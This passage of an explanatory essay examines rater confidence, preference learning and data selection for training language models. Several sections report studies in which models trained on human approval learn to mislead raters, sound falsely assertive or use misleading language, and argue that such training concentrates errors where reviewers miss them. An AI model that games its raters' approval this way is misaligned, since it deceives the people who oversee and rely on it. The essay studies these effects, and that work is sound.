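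In their first experiment, the researchers recruited 192 people online. Participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Working alone, they were right 55% of the time. When they felt they were doing better than guessing, they were right 60% of the time, so their confidence was a weak guide to their accuracy. They then discussed each question with GPT-3.5, which answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants' accuracy rose to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

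Participants moved towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, though less when it was wrong. According to Recchia and colleagues' figures, the odds participants gave to the model's answer grew about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. Someone who started 50% confident in the model's answer would end about 82% confident if it was right and 69% if it was wrong.

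Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was initially wrong. In 20 of those, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together by asking in different ways. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions wouldn't work on a model whose mistakes are consistent.

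Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73% overall, against 69% for the rest, and did better on the questions the model got wrong.

The main experiment gave people more time and better pay. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then did so again after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and once more after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

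Someone with no idea of the answer should become more confident after reading one from a source that is right 75% of the time. Surprisingly, on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, participants' average confidence in its answer rose again after they researched it. Many took the absence of a clear contradiction as support. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Confidence in wrong answers also rose among the 39 participants who were offered $15 for every correct answer.

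Half of the participants also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. The questions made no clear difference to accuracy (73% with them and 74% without). For the problems GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its questions were likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer.

Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. A question that GPT-4 gets wrong might also mislead anyone who searches the web for the answer. Ten other people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, though individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%. But whatever the cause, 20 minutes of research made people surer of wrong answers. A developer who kept only the answers people felt sure about after their research could have kept more of the AI's mistakes than one who kept only the answers they felt sure about beforehand.

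The judges were non-experts choosing between two answers in unfamiliar fields, and the AI models are now old. Recchia and colleagues say that the bias may be weaker with expert judges or better methods, and that their results are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. Some debate protocols, for instance, are designed to tolerate some systematic error in the judge.

### Wrong answers that read well

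The way an answer is written can also make raters too sure of it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Raters then marked whether each response contained a factual error, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a sample of responses themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of responses with a factual error were:

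| Style of response | According to raters | According to the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive responses, where raters reported the fewest. Raters reported about one error for every eleven that the researchers found in assertive responses, but more than one for every two in cautious ones. The researchers' figures are imprecise because they rest on only about 60 responses per style, but the gap for assertive responses is too large for that imprecision to explain.

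In an earlier part of the same study, raters had agreed fairly well about which responses contained factual errors (0.64 on a measure similar to kappa). Good agreement therefore didn't mean that raters would find most of the errors. Raters also tended to give assertive responses higher marks for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68), so a system trained on those marks could learn to sound confident.

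In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effects of training on human feedback. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general chat preferences. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how their raters checked programs. Raters then had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

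Training raised the share of outputs that raters approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but barely changed how many were correct. Raters approved more of the wrong outputs:

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

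On the reading task, raters also called more of the wrong answers correct with 100% confidence. The payment scheme deliberately discouraged raters from answering "50%", so this result does not count directly against the premise that confidence is a good sign of accuracy. Wen and colleagues caution against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities.

A bigger problem with the study is that major bugs may explain much of its result, according to Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's review of its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy for a model to game. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. According to a comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online post of the critique,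 Wen has defended the setup as realistic.

The bugs affected how the models were trained, but people still judged the resulting outputs, and on the reading task they approved most of the wrong ones. The study is therefore still some evidence that people can be confidently wrong about an AI system's answers, but much weaker evidence that ordinary feedback training makes this more common. The critics still write, in *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, that optimising for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead, and that this has already happened in systems people use.

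Two other papers support that view. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model's answers before and after feedback training. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. On a set of marketplace questions, the model also used four kinds of misleading language more often, including unverified claims and true statements chosen to give a false impression.

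*RLHS* (2025) had people use a chatbot in a marketplace setting. One group rated it without knowing how their choices would turn out, and another rated it after finding out. The second group was significantly less satisfied with a model trained on ordinary feedback. A model trained with simulated outcomes scored slightly lower before people knew the results but significantly higher afterward. Even careful raters in the first group could be wrong, because they didn't yet have the relevant facts.

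### Which errors survive training

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a more general argument for why errors in AI work could become harder to spot. The paper is about AI agents that do safety research, but its reasoning applies wherever developers train a system on human approval.

On some tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed, so approval doesn't reliably indicate correctness. Training on approval makes outputs look right to reviewers because it discourages the errors they notice but not the ones they miss. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them, even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone.

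Suppose a system's outputs contain 50 obvious flaws, of which raters catch 90%, and 50 convincing ones, of which they catch 10%. Raters catch half of the flaws overall. If training then removes as many flaws of each kind as the raters caught, 5 obvious and 45 convincing flaws remain. The system now has half as many flaws, but raters can expect to catch only 9 of the remaining 50, or 18%.

Training has added no new convincing flaws here, but it might if a convincing wrong answer earns the same approval as a correct one and is easier to produce, as it often will be when the system can't solve the problem. Bowkis and colleagues add that reviewers share biases and AI agents share training data, so the same mistake may appear in many places and many reviewers may miss it.

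This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and the authors acknowledge that many errors in current AI research output are relatively easy to catch. How much the argument matters depends on whether training on approval mostly teaches a system to do better work or to make more convincing mistakes. The failed rerun by Chandna and colleagues is weak evidence that such training doesn't automatically make mistakes more convincing.

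An invented example shows what the second outcome would do to the confidence rule. Raters give 1,000 answers. They are sure of 700, of which 95% are right, and unsure of 300, of which 60% are right. Training then adds 70 convincing flaws among the outputs they feel sure about, and each one turns a right answer into a wrong one:

| | Sure answers (700) | Unsure answers (300) | All answers (1,000) |
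| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong at first | 35 (5%) | 120 (40%) | 155 (15.5%) |
| Wrong after training | 105 (15%) | 120 (40%) | 225 (22.5%) |

At first, the rule cuts the error rate from 15.5% to 5%. After training, the answers raters are sure of are wrong 15% of the time, almost as often as the full, unfiltered set was at first. The raters are still sure of 700 answers and may agree with each other as much as ever, so no one could tell from their confidence that the error rate has tripled.

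The filter still helps, since an error rate of 15% is better than 22.5%. Dropping the unsure answers would stop improving accuracy only if the sure ones were wrong at least 40% of the time. But the filter removes none of the convincing flaws, so they affect 10% of the answers the developer keeps, compared with 7% of all answers. If these flaws share a pattern, such as a confident tone, the reward model's training data will favor that pattern slightly more consistently after filtering.

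### Checking confidence against known answers

A defender of the rule can reply that developers can check raters' confidence by mixing in some comparisons whose correct answers they already know and seeing how often raters are right when they feel sure. In the example above, 100 such comparisons would be enough to notice the change, because raters would get about 5 wrong before training and about 15 after it, a difference that chance would rarely produce. *IFRS Compliance Verification* cites earlier work in which even small numbers of known answers substantially improved estimates of raters' quality.

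This reply is good but incomplete. A developer can replace a rater's stated 95% with a measured 85%, and can apply the same correction to AI judges, whose stated confidence often doesn't match their accuracy, according to *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*. But lowering every 95% to 85% doesn't reveal which 15% of the answers are wrong, so the developer still has to find them.

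Developers could also try to make raters less biased. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues ran an experiment with most of the national risk analysts in one European country and found that training reduced their confirmation bias. But those analysts weren't judging the outputs of a system trained on their approval, and such a system might find new ways to mislead its raters.

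The test comparisons also need to resemble what the system produces now. If a developer wrote them before training, raters may get 95% of them right while missing new flaws in current outputs. Larger tests are needed to catch rare flaws. If a convincing flaw appears in 1% of the outputs raters feel sure about, 100 randomly chosen test comparisons will contain no example of it about 37% of the time.

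The tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues most may have no known answers to test against. They suggest practising on substitutes, such as questions that specialists can answer but ordinary raters can't, or research problems whose results came out too late for the AI system to have learnt them. These would show how well confidence predicts correctness on problems people have solved, but developers would have to assume that it predicts correctness about as well on unsolved ones.

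When specialists can determine the correct answers, a developer can have them check a random sample of the outputs that raters felt sure about. In the invented example, a sample of 100 would contain about ten of the convincing flaws. The developer would miss these flaws if specialists checked only the answers that raters doubted.

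## How much a near-tie comparison can teach

The confidence rule's second premise is that answers to doubtful questions teach little or do harm. In theory, this is true of some near ties and badly wrong about others, depending largely on how much the two outputs differ. Most of the theory assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so that even a doubtful answer leans slightly towards the better output. That assumption fails for hidden differences, where doubtful answers can do harm.

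### The algorithm's uncertainty and the rater's

Researchers measure uncertainty in bits. If a question has two possible answers with chances p and 1 − p, the uncertainty about the answer, called its entropy, is

uncertainty = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when the chances are 50/50, about 0.47 bits when they are 90/10, and 0 when the answer is certain. One choice between two outputs can therefore provide at most 1 bit.

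Information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about what the rater wants, is awkward to calculate directly, but there is an easier way to get the same number. The total uncertainty about the rater's wants and the answer together is the same whichever of the two comes first:

uncertainty about wants + uncertainty about the answer once wants are known = uncertainty about the answer + uncertainty about wants once the answer is known

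Moving one term to each side gives

information gain = algorithm's uncertainty about the answer − rater's own uncertainty about the answer

The rater's own uncertainty is how unpredictable the choice would be to someone who already knew what the rater wants, averaged over everything the rater might want. Bıyık and colleagues use this version of the formula to explain that information gain leads to easy questions because it subtracts this uncertainty.

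In the household robot example, "4.9 or 5.1?" and "2 or 8?" both split the initial range of 0 to 10 metres per second at 5. The robot can't predict either answer, so its uncertainty about each is 1 bit.

To work out the owner's uncertainty, suppose that each metre per second away from the preferred speed lowers the true reward by 1, and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. An owner who prefers 7 is 2.1 away from 4.9 and 1.9 away from 5.1. The true gap is 0.2, so the owner picks 5.1 only 55% of the time. Offered 2 or 8, the same owner faces a true gap of 4 and picks 8 about 98% of the time. Averaging over all possible owners gives these figures, in bits:

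| Question (metres per second) | Robot's uncertainty | Owner's uncertainty | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.9 or 5.1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 4 or 6 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 2 or 8 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 5 or 20 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

The robot would have to ask "4.9 or 5.1?" more than a hundred times to expect as much information as it would from asking "2 or 8?" once. But the last row shows that easy questions can be useless too, because the robot already knows that every owner would choose 5 over 20.

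Even the question "2 or 8?" yields less than one bit, because owners who prefer speeds close to 5 dislike both options about equally. No question in the table is both informative and easy for every owner.

The figures also depend on how finely the owner can judge speed. If the owner were ten times as sensitive, "4.9 or 5.1?" would yield 0.47 bits and "2 or 8?" would yield 0.98. An algorithm that chooses questions this way therefore needs a realistic model of the rater, and Bıyık and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of their method.

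The best questions also get harder as the robot learns. Once it has narrowed the preferred speed to between 4 and 6, "2 or 8?" yields only about 0.19 bits, and spreading the two speeds further apart doesn't help. The remaining possibilities are so similar that the owner has only a mild preference either way. So a developer who starts with easy questions will eventually run out of easy questions that are useful, and must stop or ask questions that raters find hard.

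### Why volume removal can pick identical options

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal, a popular method that looks for the question whose answer should rule out the most possibilities. For two options, its score works out as

score = 1 − (predicted chance of A)² − (predicted chance of B)²

The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever the algorithm expects a 50/50 answer, whatever the reason for the even odds. The first four questions in the table, including "5 or 5?", all score 0.5. Bıyık and colleagues proved that no question can score higher than one whose options are all identical. Information gain gives such a question the lowest possible score.

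Volume removal had nevertheless worked reasonably well in earlier robotics research. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of searching all possible questions. The search tends to get stuck on a fairly good question before it finds the useless one that scores best.

To compare the two methods, they simulated four tasks: a simple mathematical system, driving a car, tossing an object into a basket and reaching for something with a robot arm. For each task, they generated 100 simulated users with random preferences and let each method choose from 500,000 possible questions. Information gain learnt the users' preferences faster on all four tasks.

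They also tried letting the simulated users answer "About Equal". Under their formula, a user gives this answer 46% of the time when the true gap is 0 and 10% of the time when it is 3. The option reduced wrong answers under both methods. It helped volume removal in particular, because showing two identical options no longer got the best score. On three of the four tasks, the algorithm also learnt faster when it used the "About Equal" answers than when it threw them away (on the fourth, it made little difference). An "About Equal" answer can therefore be informative, since it suggests that the two rewards are close.

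The simulated users answered according to the same formula that the algorithm used to interpret their answers. Real people won't follow that formula exactly, so Bıyık and colleagues ran a small user study, with 15 people for the driving and tossing tasks and 12 for a physical robot arm. Participants first ranked the features of the task by importance, to encourage them to answer consistently. Each then answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had chosen each one. They had to pick one of the two options every time.

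Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. They could also tell the two options apart more often, although this difference was statistically significant only for driving and tossing. For those two tasks, the researchers produced a final behaviour from what each method had learnt, and participants preferred the one from information gain.

This is good evidence against choosing questions only because the algorithm can't predict the answer. It is weaker evidence for the confidence rule, because information gain also rejects easy questions with predictable answers. In the simulations, information gain's questions also led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than questions chosen at random, and most of the contrast with volume removal came from how hard volume removal's questions were.

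Both methods choose one question at a time without planning ahead. The original paper included a proof that information gain would still come close to the best possible series of questions. But *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a longer treatment of the same method, states that information gain has no such guarantee. One reason is that an earlier answer can make a later question more valuable than it first appeared.

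A developer can also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, for example to reflect the time it takes to answer, and stop when no remaining question's gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.05 bits for each question to the robot's owner, "2 or 8?" would be well worth asking at first, while "4.9 or 5.1?" never would be.

### Getting every pair in the right order

Yao Zhao and Kwang-Sung Jun reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* because they have a different goal. They start with a fixed collection of pairs and want a reward model that orders every pair correctly, using as few labels as possible. They argue that a reward model should do more than pick the best answer. If the true order of three answers is A, B, C, a model that correctly puts A first may still confuse B and C.

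For each pair, their algorithm keeps an estimated reward gap and a margin of error. Suppose it has these three estimates:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Is the order settled? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 3 | 2 | Yes, the gap is at least 1 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1 | No, the gap could be anywhere from −0.8 to 1.2 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.1 | Yes, the gap is at least 0.1 |

Several earlier methods would ask about the first pair, because its gap is the most uncertain. Zhao and Jun would ask about the second, because more precision on the first wouldn't change which output the model ranks higher. Their simpler algorithm picks the pair with the highest value of

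margin of error − size of estimated gap

This comes to −1, 0.8 and −0.1 for the three pairs. The algorithm therefore tends to query near ties, except those whose order it has already established.

Their main algorithm plans how to divide the labels among all the pairs. Ideally, it would choose the division that makes the largest value of this ratio as small as possible:

uncertainty about a pair's gap / size of its true gap

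A pair with a true gap of 0.1 needs an estimate ten times as precise as a pair with a true gap of 1. Since nobody knows the true gaps in advance, the algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it estimates the gaps, sets aside the pairs whose order now looks clear, and then estimates the rest more precisely. Zhao and Jun proved that the main term in the number of labels it needs is within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum, although that factor grows with the largest true gap.

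One of their examples shows how many labels this can save. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, so an answer about one teaches nothing about the others. The true gap is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. A method that keeps cycling through all the pairs until every order is clear needs on the order of 100/0.1², or 10,000 labels. A method that concentrates on the last pair once the others are clear needs on the order of 100 + 1/0.1², or 200 labels, half of them for that one near tie. (Both figures leave out constants and slowly growing terms.)

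Zhao and Jun also tested their simpler algorithm on Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses. They trained a small reward model on top of a frozen language model and added labels 50 at a time. On average over 50 runs, their algorithm predicted held-out choices better than five alternatives. One alternative always picked the pairs closest to a tie. It lagged at first, when the model's estimates of which pairs were close were still poor, but nearly caught up by the end.

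That alternative, always picking the closest pairs, did much worse than all the other methods, including random selection, on an artificial problem with 100 pairs. Zhao and Jun's main algorithm did best. The true gap was between 0.61 and 1 in 60 of the pairs and below 0.1 in the other 40. The 40 hard pairs all tested essentially the same thing, and the closest-pairs method used most of its labels on them, which left the order of many easy pairs uncertain.

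The experiment on chatbot responses drew on stored labels that people had given years earlier instead of collecting new ones, so it couldn't show whether raters get tired or careless when they see one near tie after another. The theory also assumes that every true gap is larger than zero. If two outputs were exactly equally good, the margin of error would keep shrinking around zero without ever settling the order, and the algorithm could use most of its labels on that pair.

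### Near ties between similar and different outputs

Fisher information helps to explain why the two groups of researchers disagree about near ties. It measures how precisely a set of answers can pin down the quantities in a statistical model, here the weights that the rater gives to different features of an output. Liu and colleagues give the contribution of one comparison as

information = p × (1 − p) × z zᵀ

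Here p is the chance that the rater prefers output A, and z is the list of differences between the two outputs, one for each feature. The first part, p × (1 − p), is largest at an even split, where it is 0.25. It falls to 0.09 when p is 90% and to about 0.01 when p is 99%. The second part, z zᵀ, is the table of all pairwise products of the differences, so it grows with their square.

Suppose a rater cares about only two things, accuracy and brevity, and gives each a weight of 1. Here are three comparisons:

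| Comparison | Chance of A with an accuracy weight of 1 | Chance of A with an accuracy weight of 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is 0.1 points more accurate, B is 0.1 points briefer | 50% | 50.5% |
| A is 3 points more accurate, B is 3 points briefer | 50% | 65% |
| A is 3 points more accurate and 3 points briefer | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The first two comparisons are equally hard for the rater, but the second is more informative. If the rater cared slightly more about accuracy than the developer thought, answers to the second would change noticeably, while answers to the first would hardly change. By the formula, the second carries 900 times as much information about the accuracy weight as the first (2.25 against 0.0025, if the brevity weight is already known) and about 100 times as much as the third, which the rater finds trivially easy.

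A developer who asked only questions like the third would learn that the rater likes both accuracy and brevity, but not how much brevity the rater would give up for accuracy. To learn that, the developer has to ask the rater to choose between a more accurate answer and a shorter one, and the most informative of these choices are the ones on which the rater is torn.

The robot's questions were different because the two options differed only in speed. When outputs differ in only one respect, the only way to make a comparison closer is to make the outputs more alike, which also makes it less informative. The table below assumes a single feature with a true weight of 1:

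| Difference between the outputs | Chance of picking the better one | Information about the weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

The most informative comparison here is one the rater gets right about 92% of the time, which is a good reason to ask fairly easy questions. A developer who insisted on near certainty would still lose information, because comparisons the rater almost never gets wrong reveal little about how strong the preference is.

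So the second premise mostly holds for near ties between similar outputs, but not when the outputs are very different. Filtering only on raters' doubt removes both kinds of near tie. A developer could do better by also checking how different the outputs are, although a reward model may not represent every difference that matters to people.

All of this assumes that raters can see the differences between the outputs. In the loan example, raters split 5–5 between a correct formula and a clearly explained wrong one because most of them tested neither. If the reward model can represent both correctness and clarity, the even vote suggests that raters would give up a correct formula for a clearer explanation, even though most of them didn't know they were making that choice. The comparison counts as highly informative under the Fisher formula because the two outputs are so different, so the answers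 would shift the weights a long way in the wrong direction. The second premise is therefore right that some doubtful answers do harm, and they can do the most harm on comparisons that would be very informative if raters understood them.

### The price in votes

Near ties are also expensive if the developer wants to know which output is better in a particular pair. The table shows roughly how many independent votes it takes for the majority to be right 95% of the time:

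| Chance that one rater picks the better output | True gap | Votes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 2.2 | 3 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 9 |
| 60% | 0.4 | About 65 |
| 55% | 0.2 | About 270 |
| 51% | 0.04 | About 6,800 |

When the vote is close to an even split, halving the true gap roughly quadruples the number of votes the developer needs to detect it, because random variation in the vote share shrinks only with the square root of the number of voters.

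*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) favors near ties despite the extra votes they need. Its algorithm is meant to find which of several AI models is best for each kind of prompt. After a short phase of random comparisons, it picks pairs of models with a probability proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that one model beats the other. An evenly matched pair therefore comes up 2.8 times as often as a pair in which one model wins 90% of the time. That is a mild preference, given that settling a near tie can take 90 times as many votes. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons each, the algorithm often found better models than random choice of pairs did, while some other methods that looked for informative pairs did worse than random choice.

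A developer who is training a reward model can avoid most of this effort, because the votes can be spread across different pairs. If one output is 3 points more accurate and the other is 3 points better on brevity in each of a hundred different comparisons, one vote on each comparison is enough to estimate the accuracy weight to within about 0.13. If the outputs differed by only 0.1 points, the margin would be about 4, which is too wide to be useful for a weight of 1. The developer can learn what raters generally want even if they never find out which output is better in most of the pairs.

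The size of the loss from getting a pair wrong also matters. Suppose a developer takes a single vote on each comparison and accepts the answer. With a true gap of 0.2, the rater is wrong 45% of the time, but each mistake loses only 0.2, so the average loss is 0.09. With a true gap of 2.2, the rater is wrong only 10% of the time, but the average loss is 0.22. So the next vote may be more useful on the easier comparison, even though its answer is already more reliable.

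Zhao and Jun count every wrongly ordered pair as one error, however small the true gap, so near ties matter more in their measure than they do here. Roy and colleagues instead measure how much worse the chosen model is than the best one, so confusing two almost equally good models adds only a small error.

The reassuring result for near ties holds only if the true gap is small. If the gap is 3 and raters can barely see it, they may still be right only 55% of the time, but the average loss is 1.35, which is 15 times the loss for a true gap of 0.2 at the same accuracy. A developer who treats all near ties as unimportant saves money on true ties but also neglects large gaps that raters can barely see, where mistakes do the most harm.

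### When noise grows near the boundary

In theory, active learning reduces the number of questions most when an algorithm is looking for a boundary. Suppose a developer wants to know how many extra words of explanation a typical rater will accept before preferring a shorter answer, and the limit could be anywhere from 0 to 1,024 words. If raters always answered correctly, the developer could ask about 512 words, then about the middle of whichever half remained, and so on. Ten questions would locate the limit to within one word.

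Random carelessness does little harm here. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, whatever the length, the developer can ask seven raters at each step and follow the majority. With seventy votes in total, the developer gets all ten steps right about 97% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry formula describes a harder problem, because raters become less reliable as the question approaches their limit. Suppose they answer correctly 55% of the time when the length is 16 words from their limit. It then takes about 270 votes to be 95% sure which side of the limit that length is on. At 8 words away it takes about 1,100 votes, at 4 words about 4,300, and at a single word about 69,000. The last few steps take far more votes than all the earlier ones combined. The same pattern appears in Zhao and Jun's example, where the number of labels needed for the hardest pair grows with one over the square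 of the pair's true gap.

Under these conditions, it makes sense to stop well before the boundary is exact. A rater who hardly notices 16 extra words won't be much happier with a system that gets the limit right to the word.

If the Bradley-Terry curve is right and the developer knows how steep it is, answers about lengths further from the limit also help to locate it. An answer to a question that raters get right 90% of the time gives about 36% as much information as an answer at the limit itself (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, against 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). A developer who asked only questions of that kind would need about 2.8 times as many answers for the same precision. At 99%, it would take about 25 times as many. If hard questions take raters three times as long, asking 2.8 times as many easy ones might take slightly less time overall.

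But the developer can locate the limit from distant answers only by assuming the shape of the curve. Suppose 90% of raters accept 300 extra words and 10% accept 700. Since the Bradley-Terry curve is symmetrical, the developer would put the limit at 500. In reality, raters might tolerate up to about 600 extra words and then quickly lose patience, or they might begin to lose interest at 400. Either way, the answers at 300 and 700 could be the same. To find out, the developer would have to ask about lengths near 500, where the model predicts raters will be split.

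## What happens when hard comparisons are dropped, kept or sought out

Several groups have tested the second premise by training language models with and without hard comparisons. Their results seem to conflict. One group improved its models by dropping the hard half of the data, while another trained almost entirely on hard pairs and did about as well as with the full dataset. The results differ partly because the groups measured difficulty in different ways. None measured it by asking people how sure they were.

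### Dropping the pairs that models get wrong

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for dropping hard pairs. The study used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (versions of Mistral, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2) and two public datasets. The larger dataset, UltraFeedback, has about 61,000 pairs of answers, rated by a language model instead of people.

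To measure difficulty, they split each dataset in half at random, trained a model on one half with DPO, and checked how well it predicted the labels in the other half. They did this in both directions for three random splits, so each pair got a score from three models that hadn't trained on it. The score is the validation loss:

validation loss = −log(predicted chance of the labelled preference)

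If a model gives the labelled winner a 95% chance of being preferred, the loss is 0.05. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 5% it is 3.0. A near tie therefore gets a moderate loss, and the highest losses go to pairs where the model predicts the opposite of the label.

Gao and colleagues then trained each model in three ways: on all the pairs in random order, on all the pairs from easiest to hardest, and on the easiest pairs only (half of UltraFeedback, or 60% of the smaller dataset). They used a reward model to judge the trained models' answers against GPT-4 Turbo's on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests. On UltraFeedback, including the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across the four models. The order of the pairs made little difference once the hard ones were removed.

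With an AI judge in place of the reward model, dropping the hard half raised Llama 3's win rate from 18.2% to 24.9% and Mistral's from 15.1% to 27.1%. (These figures are length-controlled, meaning that the benchmark corrects for AI judges' liking for long answers.)

Examples show what this kind of difficulty involves. In the easiest pairs, the losing answer is full of giggles and bouncing. Near the point where performance began to fall, one prompt is to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and another is to translate from Japanese into Filipino. In one of the hardest pairs, the prompt is a multiple-choice question about World Cup tickets, and an excited ramble that never picks an option is labeled better than the plain answer "Yes."

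A rater with a calculator could work out the sum in seconds, so it is hard for the model but not for the rater. The World Cup pair looks mislabelled. The confidence rule would probably keep the sum pair, and it might well keep the World Cup pair with the opposite label.

Gao and colleagues argue that labelling mistakes aren't the main problem, because reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help. This is weak evidence, because if 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would have left 70% wrong. A more careful test reversed only the labels that a separate reward model flagged as mistaken, and it raised Mistral's win rate by just 0.3 percentage points. That supports their view, provided that the reward model flagged the right labels.

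They think instead that hard pairs are beyond a small model's abilities. In a test with three sizes of Qwen 2.5, the best share of the data to train on was about 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. If that trend continues, dropping hard pairs might hurt the largest models more than it helps them, but three small models are too few to tell.

Dropping hard pairs also lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Mistral scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO on all the pairs and 14.5% after DPO on the easy half. Some of the fall came from formatting, because the model often gave the right answer in a chatty style that the test didn't accept. But Gao and colleagues also blame the filter for removing mathematical examples, much as Meta's filter removed challenging coding prompts. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of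 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models also scored about 1 to 6 points lower with the easy half than with all the pairs.

### Keeping close pairs as answers to imitate

Other researchers call a pair hard when its two answers are about equally good. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted a pair as hard if the AI ratings that come with UltraFeedback differed by less than 0.5 between its two answers. This gave 7,387 hard pairs, about an eighth of the dataset.

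They first confirmed that DPO learns poorly from pairs with close ratings. They drew 5,000 pairs from each of three groups, with wide, medium and narrow rating gaps, and trained a separate Llama 3 8B model on each set. Models trained on pairs with wider gaps performed better.

One likely reason is a side effect of DPO called likelihood displacement. DPO widens the implied reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers, which depends only on relative changes in their probabilities. If training halves the preferred answer's probability and cuts the rejected answer's to a quarter, the gap grows by β × log 2, just as it would if training had doubled the preferred answer's probability and left the other unchanged. But in the first case, the model becomes less likely to give either answer and more likely to give one that nobody compared. Pang and colleagues suggest this happens more with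 similar answers, because small differences between them give unstable training signals.

Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on the pairs with wide gaps, starting with the widest. It then trains the model to imitate the preferred answer from each close pair, ignoring the rejected one. Imitation raises the probability of the preferred answer directly, which avoids the displacement.

Pang and colleagues compared MixDPO with DPO on all the pairs and with the method of Gao and colleagues, which drops half. GPT-4.1 was the judge. For Llama 3 8B, the results were:

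| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| DPO on the easy half | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 and on MT-Bench, a test of conversations, but worst on Arena-Hard, which uses harder requests. With Mistral, it roughly matched or beat ordinary DPO on all three.

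The table also casts some doubt on dropping hard comparisons. In these results, training on the easy half no longer improved the length-controlled win rate, and in a further test on a stronger version of Llama 3 it scored 3.3%, against 19.5% for ordinary DPO. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, so the poor results may be due more to the set-up than to the method. Still, they suggest that the large gains from dropping aren't easy to reproduce.

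MixDPO is also sensitive to how the pairs are divided. When Pang and colleagues raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 1.5, MixDPO imitated the preferred answers from about 30,700 pairs instead of comparing the two answers in each pair. Its length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training. When they kept the cut-off at 0.5 but swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next closest, the win rate fell to 8.7%.

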